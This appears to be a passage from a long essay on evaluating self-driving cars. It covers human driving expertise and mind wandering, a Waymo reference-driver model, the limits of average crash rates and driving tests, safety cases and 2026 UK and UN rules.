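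He would not have accepted a car as an expert so easily. In his view, learners get beyond competence only if they care about their successes and mistakes, whereas chess computers "do not give a damn" about winning. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who stayed emotionally detached stopped improving. People may need to care in order to become experts, but skill in general now seems not to require it. Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, and nothing suggests that they feel remorse. Penalties in reinforcement learning, like remorse, make a bad choice less likely next time.

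Critics have also questioned whether the model describes people accurately. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy argued in 2009 that the evidence for it was weak. Dreyfus's experiment had one subject, the chess master Julio Kaplan, who added up numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus took this to show that strong players hardly need analysis, but grandmasters make more serious mistakes in rapid games. The philosopher John McDowell objected that an action can be rational without deliberation. An expert who brakes on the ramp without thinking can usually explain afterwards why she did it.

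### Spotting trouble early

A similar experiment on driving had the opposite result to Kaplan's. In a hazard-perception test, people watch film shot from a driver's seat and press a button when they see trouble developing. Experienced drivers usually respond sooner than novices, though some studies have found no difference. In 1999 Frank McKenna and Peter Farrand had drivers take the test while saying letters at random. The extra task affected experienced drivers more than novices, though it should have affected them less if experience had made the skill automatic. An expert may brake for a ramp without thinking, but looking out for hazards evidently takes attention.

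Much of the skill of driving is prediction. David Crundall and colleagues stopped films just before a hazard appeared and asked drivers what would happen next. Experienced drivers generally did better than novices, even though the test didn't measure reaction speed. Anuj Pradhan and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 72 people in a simulator as they approached places where something might be hidden, such as a crossing behind a parked truck. Drivers aged 16 and 17 looked in the right place about a third of the time, drivers in their twenties about half the time, and drivers aged 60 to 75, who presumably had the slowest reactions, about two thirds of the time.

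These tests also predict crashes, though only modestly. Mark Horswill and colleagues reported in 2015 that Queensland drivers who failed the state's test were about 25 per cent more likely to crash in the following year, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove.

The results fit a compromise better than they fit the Dreyfus model. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) describes complex skills as automatic routines that work together with limited attention. It adds that people tend to perform a skill worse when they think about how they are doing it.

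### How often drivers' minds wander

Drivers give much of their attention to things other than driving. Burdett, Charlton and Starkey (2018), in *Inside the commuting driver’s wandering mind*, sampled the thoughts of 11 people driving between home and work. Their minds were wandering in 63 per cent of the samples, and in another 18 per cent they were thinking about nothing in particular.

Simulator studies give similar figures. Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, had nine people drive the same empty highway twice a day for five days. A tone sounded every minute or so, and the drivers reported what they had just been thinking about. They had been daydreaming 70 per cent of the time. In about a third of those cases they hadn't noticed they were daydreaming until they heard the tone, though this doesn't show that they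 failed to see the road. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Boring Roads Lead to Distracted Driving* reports a figure of 41 per cent on simulated roads with oncoming traffic and junctions.

*Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* (Zhu and Lin, 2026), the most recent of these studies, followed 48 young adults through an hour of simulated driving. The half whose questionnaire answers suggested a risky style were off task about 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for the safer half.

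Drivers sometimes drive more steadily when their minds wander. Baldwin and colleagues found that daydreaming drivers held their lane more steadily and made fewer steering corrections, and in Zhu and Lin's study their speed varied about 17 per cent less. But the daydreamers' brains responded more weakly to the tone, which suggests that they took in less of what was unexpected. A review by Traficante, Tinella and colleagues (2025), *Driving-related factors affecting mind-wandering behind the wheel*, links mind wandering with slower reactions and with straying from the lane, so the evidence on steering is mixed.

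*The distracted mind on the wheel*, a study of drivers in an emergency ward, found that those whose minds had been wandering were more often responsible for their crash, even after allowing for alcohol and sleepiness. In her thesis *Mind wandering during everyday driving* (2018), Burdett nevertheless calls mind wandering a normal part of safe driving. Both can be right, because inattention rarely leads to a crash on ordinary roads. In the Insurance Institute's study, people had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. Even if drivers daydreamed for half their miles and, implausibly, every crash happened during those miles, they would cover more than 120,000 daydreaming miles per crash.

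Zhu and Lin also tried to detect daydreaming automatically from the driving, the driver's eye movements and signals such as heart rate and sweating. Their best method used the ten seconds of data before each question and was right about 53 per cent of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50. This result supports the suggestion from Armstrong's example that driving reveals little about the driver's mind.

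### Judging speed from a growing image

People have no direct way to measure how fast they are catching up with a vehicle ahead, but they can see its image grow. If the vehicle has width W, is at distance D and gets closer at speed v, then the angle it fills at the eye and the rate at which that angle grows are roughly

angle = W/D

growth = Wv/D²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives D/v, the time until impact. The psychologist David Lee pointed out in 1976 that a driver could therefore judge when to brake without knowing the vehicle's size, distance or speed.

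This works only if the growth is fast enough to see. Errol Hoffmann and Rudolf Mortimer put the threshold at about 0.003 radians per second in 1996. Setting the growth equal to that gives the distance at which a driver can first notice it:

D = √(Wv/0.003)

For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that distance is 77 metres, or 7.7 seconds before impact. At 30 metres per second, as when a motorway driver comes up behind a stationary car, the distance is 134 metres but the time is only 4.5 seconds. For a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide, closing at 10 metres per second, the time is 5.2 seconds. Experiments have also found that people expect a motorcycle to reach them later than a car at the same distance and speed.

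A driverless car with radar measures closing speed directly, so it doesn't need this method and avoids its errors. When a driver misjudges a motorcycle's speed, the fault is in her eyesight, and nobody would say she doesn't understand motorcycles. A machine that avoids the mistake has better instruments.

### A model of a surprised driver

The growing image is also the input to a model of human drivers that Waymo uses to judge its cars. A team from Delft University of Technology and Waymo described the model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that brains act to reduce surprise, meaning departures from what a creature both expects and prefers. For example, a driver expects and prefers oncoming cars to stay on their own side of the road.

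Several times a second, the model goes through these steps:

1. It receives the angle that the other vehicle fills and the growth of that angle. It can't detect growth below a threshold.
2. It estimates the vehicle's position and speed, and projects many paths the vehicle might take. Lawful paths get more weight until the other driver breaks a rule.
3. It scores its current plan for the risk of a crash, thin safety margins, leaving the lane, harsh braking or steering, and lost speed. The worse the score, the faster surprise builds up.
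4. If the accumulated surprise reaches a set level, it tries a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the best score. Otherwise it carries on.
5. It outputs acceleration and steering. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run of the model, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes. The simulated driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 for surprise to build up and 0.2 to move a foot, so the second car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

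Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations. When a car ahead braked, the model's response times over 896 runs rose with the gap between the cars, much as people's do. For an oncoming car that swerves across the road, they had results from a Leeds simulator that tested about 21 people at each of three angles. At the middle angle, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of its runs. At the other two angles, people and the model usually escaped, and in the same direction.

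A third situation is better evidence, because the researchers did not adjust the model to fit it. A car turns right at a red light into the path of a driver who has a green one, either after waiting at the line or without stopping. The researchers compared 96 runs of the model in each version with the first responses of 26 people in a Canadian simulator. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's. Like the people, the model usually avoided a crash when the other car had been waiting, and often crashed when it came through without stopping. However, the model's reaction times varied less than the people's. It has also been tested so far with only one other vehicle at a time, and that vehicle never responds to the model's actions.

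The researchers also removed parts of the model to see which mattered. Removing the assumption that others obey the rules let it avoid nearly every crash at the junction. But it also made the model unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because the model now allowed for any car swerving at any moment. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate at the middle angle from 82 to 52 per cent. If the model is right, people crash in these situations partly because they trust other drivers and partly because they don't have time to consider enough alternatives.

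The good fit is weaker evidence for active inference itself. The researchers had to add the gradual build-up of surprise as a separate mechanism, because the model otherwise reacted much too fast. Removing the value the model places on gathering information, a central idea of the theory, made little difference in these tests. The researchers acknowledge that the model without it resembles a standard engineering method, though they found that valuing information matters when something blocks the driver's view.

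Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and says it represents a "careful, competent" human. Waymo's previous model mainly predicted when an attentive driver would react, and ReD also predicts what that driver would do. But the simulator data came from ordinary volunteers, many of whom crashed, so ReD is probably closer to a typical alert driver than to an excellent one. A car that beats ReD is better than such a driver at escaping sudden danger.

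### The part that is not routine

Sudden emergencies are rare, but they don't require the most understanding, because a driver can't reason much in 1.4 seconds. Other rare situations leave plenty of time and are hard because the driver has to interpret them.

A police officer's wave can mean "come on", "go round" or "hurry up and stop", and may be meant for the driver behind. A driver interprets it by considering where the officer is looking and what is blocking the road. Waymo accepts that its cars must recognise the intent of such signals in context, and it uses the vision-language model for much of this. The recall over cars that did not stay stopped for officers directing traffic suggests that the cars don't yet do this reliably.

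Negotiating with a pedestrian is hard in a different way, because the driver and the pedestrian are each predicting someone who is predicting them. For example, the driver slows down, the pedestrian looks up, the driver nods, and the pedestrian crosses. ReD can't represent this because it assumes that the other party never reacts. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, extends the approach to two road users who respond to each other.

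Sometimes a driver should break a rule. If a van has broken down beside a solid centre line, most people check that the road is clear and cross the line. They can do this sensibly because they know what the line is for.

These situations test a driver's world model better than ordinary miles do, because people can drive ordinary miles while thinking partly about something else. They are not a better test of safety, since a car could interpret every gesture correctly and still often run into the vehicle in front.

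Police hand signals also stop being a good test of understanding once they become familiar. Commuters get used to an officer who directs traffic at the same junction every morning, and a network trained on thousands of raised palms could learn to stop for them as it learns to stop for red lights. A correct response is better evidence of understanding if the driver has never seen the gesture before. We also can't compare machines with people on this, because nobody seems to have measured how often people misread a police officer.

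Such scenes may be common enough to study. If a driver meets one every 500 miles, which is only a guess, someone who drives 13,500 miles a year would face 27 a year, while Waymo's cars, at 4 million miles a week, would face 8,000 a week. But counting how many went well would not show who interpreted each scene. Waymo's checking layer should block a path across a solid line, so the car would need permission to cross, perhaps through an exception that engineers wrote or advice from remote staff.

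## What follows for judging capability and safety

A car that misreads a police officer can hurt someone whether or not it has anything like a mind. People on both sides of arguments about machine understanding tend to infer what a machine can do, or how safe it is, from how they think it works. Two common mistakes are to conclude that a machine can't do much, or do much harm, because it only matches patterns, and that it is safe anywhere because it drives better than people on average.

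### Why "only pattern matching" doesn't mean harmless

The harm a machine does depends on how it behaves and what it controls. A two-tonne car that hits a pedestrian at 40 miles an hour does the same damage whether its software was following a rule, using a world model or matching the scene to old examples. Searle's man in the boot could run someone over without knowing he was driving. A lack of understanding may have made things worse when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, since a driver who knew that somebody was under the car would not have driven on.

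Pattern matching also doesn't imply a lack of ability. Proof that Waymo's cars only match patterns would not change their crash record. Chilson and Schwitzgebel relay a related warning from Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to act just like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard. Every silly mistake would reassure them, although a system that makes such mistakes can still be very powerful.

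The sceptic's remark is partly right, as a point about limits. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary pictures but fail on unusual ones. A car that depends on resemblance to its training data should likewise do worse in situations unlike that data. This is a reason to worry about the car in unfamiliar places, not a reason to call it harmless. A narrow system can do fewer kinds of harm, since software that can only drive can't defraud its passengers, but its narrowness doesn't limit how badly the car can crash.

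### Why a better average doesn't mean safe anywhere

An average depends on the mix of conditions behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has 1 crash per million miles in common conditions, where people have 4. In rare conditions, such as floods or closed lanes, the machine has 40 and people have 8. If a share r of all miles falls in rare conditions, the overall rates are

machine = 1 × (1 − r) + 40 × r = 1 + 39r

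people = 4 × (1 − r) + 8 × r = 4 + 4r

| Share of miles in rare conditions | Machine's crashes per million miles | People's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 | 4.04 |
| 8.6% | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 4.8 |

The two are equal when 1 + 39r = 4 + 4r, which gives r = 3/35, or about 8.6 per cent. The software is the same in every row. A company could move down the table by opening a service in a snowy city, or in a single evening if a power cut affected its whole fleet.

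The real gap may be much smaller than this, or may not exist. Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars crash in rare conditions, and the cars may do better than people there too. The road records are good evidence about the streets and weather in which the cars have driven, but weaker evidence as the mix of streets and weather changes.

It helps to separate the miles driven in rare conditions from the rest. In 50 million miles with 1 per cent in rare conditions, the invented machine would have about 70 crashes and people about 202. But 20 of the machine's crashes would fall in its 500,000 rare miles, where people would have only 4, and an analyst who separated those miles would notice the difference. If the rare conditions made up one mile in 10,000, there would be only 5,000 such miles and most likely no crash on any of them. Conditions that rare hardly affect the total while they stay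 rare, but the record wouldn't show what would happen if they became common.

*Ten Times Safer*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes requiring roughly a tenfold improvement on human driving overall and no worse than human driving in any single operating area, so that a company can't use a good average to hide a dangerous neighbourhood. The second requirement sensibly addresses the problem in the table, but it would still miss rare conditions scattered across one operating area, such as police roadblocks, unless someone counted those separately.

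Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, objects more strongly to judging safety by averages. In an online exchange, he predicted that for years to come society will compare driverless taxis with people incident by incident, and he called the comparison of net statistics invalid. He also called Waymo's claims overstated, which is hard to maintain about ordinary crashes now that the Insurance Institute has confirmed a large reduction. His case is stronger for particular dangers, such as passing school buses, which an excellent overall record doesn't excuse. But judging by incidents alone leaves out the crashes that a careful machine avoided, because they go unrecorded.

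### What "understanding" predicts

The table also shows how understanding, in the sense of having a usable world model, can matter in practice. A second machine, again with invented numbers, might have 1 crash per million miles in common conditions and only 3 in rare ones, because it can work out what deep water or a raised hand means for its plans. With 1 per cent of miles in rare conditions, its overall rate is 1.02, against 1.39 for the first machine. Over 10 million miles, that is about 10 crashes against 14, a difference that luck could easily produce. With 20 per cent of miles in rare conditions, the second machine's rate is 1.4, against 8.8 for the first.

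Anyone who says that the second machine understands the road and the first doesn't is therefore predicting how each will do in conditions that neither has met often. An assessor can use that prediction and try to test it. The claim that a car understands floods is no use to an assessor if the person making it doesn't expect the car to cope with floods any better than a car that doesn't understand them.

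Fortune (2015) reported that the researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle had compared Google's car with a teenage learner. They argued that practising in good conditions would make the teenager better at driving in rough ones, but that the car would need new software to improve. Fortune added that machine learning could change that.

Even in rare conditions, a driver that understands more is not always safer. A car with a poor world model might do well by stopping whenever it was unsure, provided it could tell when it should be unsure. A driver who knows all about ice can still slide on it. The people in the example presumably understand floods, yet they crash twice as often in rare conditions as in common ones.

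### One fault in every car

Two fleets with the same average failure rate can also differ in how their failures are spread over time. If 3,000 human drivers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of making a certain dangerous mistake, and they erred independently, they would make about three such mistakes a day. They would make more than ten in a day only about once in nine years. If 3,000 cars ran the same program, and on one day in 1,000 something triggered that mistake in all of them, the average would still be three a day, but all 3,000 mistakes would happen on the same day.

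Real faults usually fall between these extremes. The software release that made Waymo's cars mishandle school buses reached most of the fleet, but each car could make the error only when it encountered a school bus.

Shared software also weakens the evidence from mileage. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats each mile as a separate trial with the same risk. If every car has a fault that only snow exposes, 100 million dry miles reveal no more about it than one million.

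The same sharing makes repairs faster, because a company can correct every car within weeks. Some respondents to a British consultation listed such fleet-wide learning among the behaviours unique to automated vehicles.

Buying cars from several companies may not solve the problem, because different systems can share weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well general-purpose models perceive images, eight models from different developers all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16 per cent) on all three runs. These were not driving systems, and the questions may simply have been very hard. Still, if several carmakers build on similar general models, an assessor shouldn't assume that their cars will fail at different times.

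### Why a road test works for teenagers

A 16-year-old can start driving after a short test, and such a test might seem enough for a self-driving car too. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, has argued for a basic competency test for these cars. He told Fortune (2024) that companies confident enough to deploy them on a large scale should find it "small cake", and pointed out that Europe and China already had third-party tests while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves.

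Koopman's objection, in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), is that the test is only part of what an American teenager needs to get a licence. His argument goes like this:

1. A driving test checks knowledge of the rules, eyesight and basic skills. It hardly ever includes a burst tyre, failed brakes or another driver running a red light, though the last did happen to Koopman by chance during his own.
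2. The learner must also show a birth certificate. Being a 16-year-old human is a proxy for being able to handle ambiguity, think about consequences and become more careful when a situation is unpredictable.
3. So the examiner samples a few skills and assumes that the rest of a reasonably mature human mind comes with them.
4. Nobody knows how to check that a car has the equivalent maturity, and machine learning is notoriously bad at recognising when it is out of its depth.
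5. So a car that passes the test has met a minimum, and the examiner can't assume the rest.

Design & Reuse, a site for chip engineers, gives the example of a motorway driver who notices that the mattress on the roof of the car ahead is working loose, and drops back or changes lane before it falls. No examiner tests for this, because a person who can drive can almost always work out what to do.

The third step is the important one. It rests on Brooks's point that we can infer much more about a person's other abilities from one skilled performance than we can about a machine's. The fourth step is somewhat out of date, since Waymo's cars do request help when their software is uncertain, as one did over a school bus in Austin. But the incidents with floods and closed lanes suggest that the software doesn't always register uncertainty when it should.

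Koopman accepts that tests have some use, and he and Liu disagree less than it seems. Failing a basic test is excellent evidence that a car isn't ready. For example, the open-source Level 4 system crashed so often in trials that nobody would have needed a long safety investigation to see that it wasn't ready. Koopman thinks passing is good evidence of safety only if assessors also know that engineers designed the car properly. He points out that aircraft makers don't establish that a plane is safe by flying it around to see whether it crashes.

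### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a standard for driverless cars without mentioning understanding. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation published in June, proposes ten principles for judging whether a car meets the standard. They cover, for example, obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, following instructions from the emergency services and staying within the car's design limits.

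A careful and competent driver is better than the average one. *Ten Times Safer* objects to this standard because human driving caused more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. But that toll includes crashes by drivers who were neither careful nor competent, so it is a better argument against using the average driver as the standard. A fairer complaint is that the phrase is ambiguous, as participants in the government's workshops found. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise standard, that of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

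The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of its principles. Self-driving fleets in Britain will be too small at first to produce statistically significant results, crash risk varies between types of road, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The tenth principle requires any comparison with human drivers to use comparable places and circumstances, which accounts for changes in the mix of roads, and to use drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

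The government decided to assess behaviours instead, partly because examiners can test them before a car goes into service. It reasons that if a vehicle shows the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as those drivers. Koopman thinks we can make this inference for people but not for machines. An examiner sees only a sample of a vehicle's behaviour, and inferring the rest from that sample needs justification. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS, and the government plans to have the detailed regulations ready for the second half of 2027.

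### Safety cases and the United Nations rules

Regulators try to fill this gap with a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A company states what it claims, gives its reasons and attaches the evidence. A small part of one might run as follows:

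1. Claim: the car will not drive into water deep enough to float it.
2. Argument: it detects standing water, and it turns back unless it can tell that the water is shallow.
3. Evidence: track tests, simulated floods, checks that the simulator treats water realistically, and records from the road.

An assessor can challenge any part of a safety case. The Waymo that drove into a flood in April 2026 had detected the water, so the incident would have refuted the claim that the car responds safely to hazards, but not the claim that it detects them. An assessor could not have located that fault from a crash total. The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, and can overlook the same danger in its argument that it overlooked in its design.

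Safety cases are central to the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, show that their tests and simulations are credible, fit equipment that records safety data, and keep monitoring their cars after deployment. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts relied on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

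In two votes, countries added identical rules to two older agreements, according to an AFP report published by CTV News. Under the 1958 agreement, once one member country approves a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada are outside that agreement and voted under one from 1998, which has no such mutual recognition. An official told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, and the British government also expected early 2027, although UN News had said it would take "roughly one month".

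The rules leave much undecided. Before the vote, Britain proposed explanatory text under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, either by comparing its car with a model of such a driver or by assessing behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

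### Right once and right every time

General-purpose AI raises the same problem with averages. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that answered one correctly also answered the others, and did so again when asked a second time.

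The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 86 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. They were able to answer the questions but didn't do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-in-four score and the consistency score ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

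How much this matters depends on the job, as it did with proofs and junctions. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting a hundred answers in a row right.

The exam probably overstates how often these models fail at easy things in general. Each family of questions began with one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and reviewers kept only those on which a failure would look absurd. The exam is still a fair way to test whether a high-scoring model is unreliable. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

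Kelly and colleagues contrast these lapses with the advanced mathematics that frontier models now do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of uneven pattern "strange intelligence."

### Is behaviour enough?

Some people think assessors need to look only at behaviour. Their best argument is that only behaviour can hurt anyone. If two cars would behave identically in every situation, no difference between their networks could make one more dangerous than the other. On this view, assessors should spend their effort on testing more behaviour, especially in rare conditions. A proposal of this kind in Scientific American would give human drivers and driving software the same test, on the grounds that brains and algorithms both work by estimating probabilities.

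Evidence from inside a network can also mislead. An assessor who checked only whether the driving model ReCogDrive had an internal record of the pedestrian would have passed it, even though its plans did not account for her.

Those who think internal evidence is necessary reply that "every situation" includes untested ones, and Koopman points out that no set of tests can cover everything. Two systems can pass the same tests and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a network that had learned ellipses and one that had learned gravity would make different predictions if a second star came near. To predict how a car will behave in an untested situation, an assessor needs some reason to think that whatever made it drive well in the tests will still work there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish intelligence that is outwardly familiar, because it acts as we do, from intelligence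 that is inwardly familiar, because it works as we do. A driving test measures outward familiarity, which is enough for a teenager because we can assume the inward kind.

This second argument is right about untested conditions, but some kinds of "internal evidence" are easier to get than others. An auditor can examine how engineers designed and checked a system, which is mainly what Koopman asks for. Investigators can read a car's logs to see what it detected and which options it evaluated. Finding out what mechanism a trained network uses is much harder and remains a research problem for full-size driving systems. The British government considered making explainability one of its safety principles but decided to deal with it elsewhere. Requiring a complete account of the network before any car could operate would keep even very safe cars off the road.

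An assessor needs more evidence about how a car's software works internally when the car will drive in conditions unlike those where it has a good record. If a taxi will run on streets where the same software has already driven millions of miles, the assessor can rely mostly on that record. The record is much less informative about the taxi's first winter in a snowy city, and simulated tests help only as far as the simulator reproduces snow accurately. The assessor then has reason to examine the software's internal workings, and should ask engineers to write down what they expect the car to do before the test begins. If they have found the mechanism that makes it slow down, they should be able to predict whether it will also slow down on black ice.
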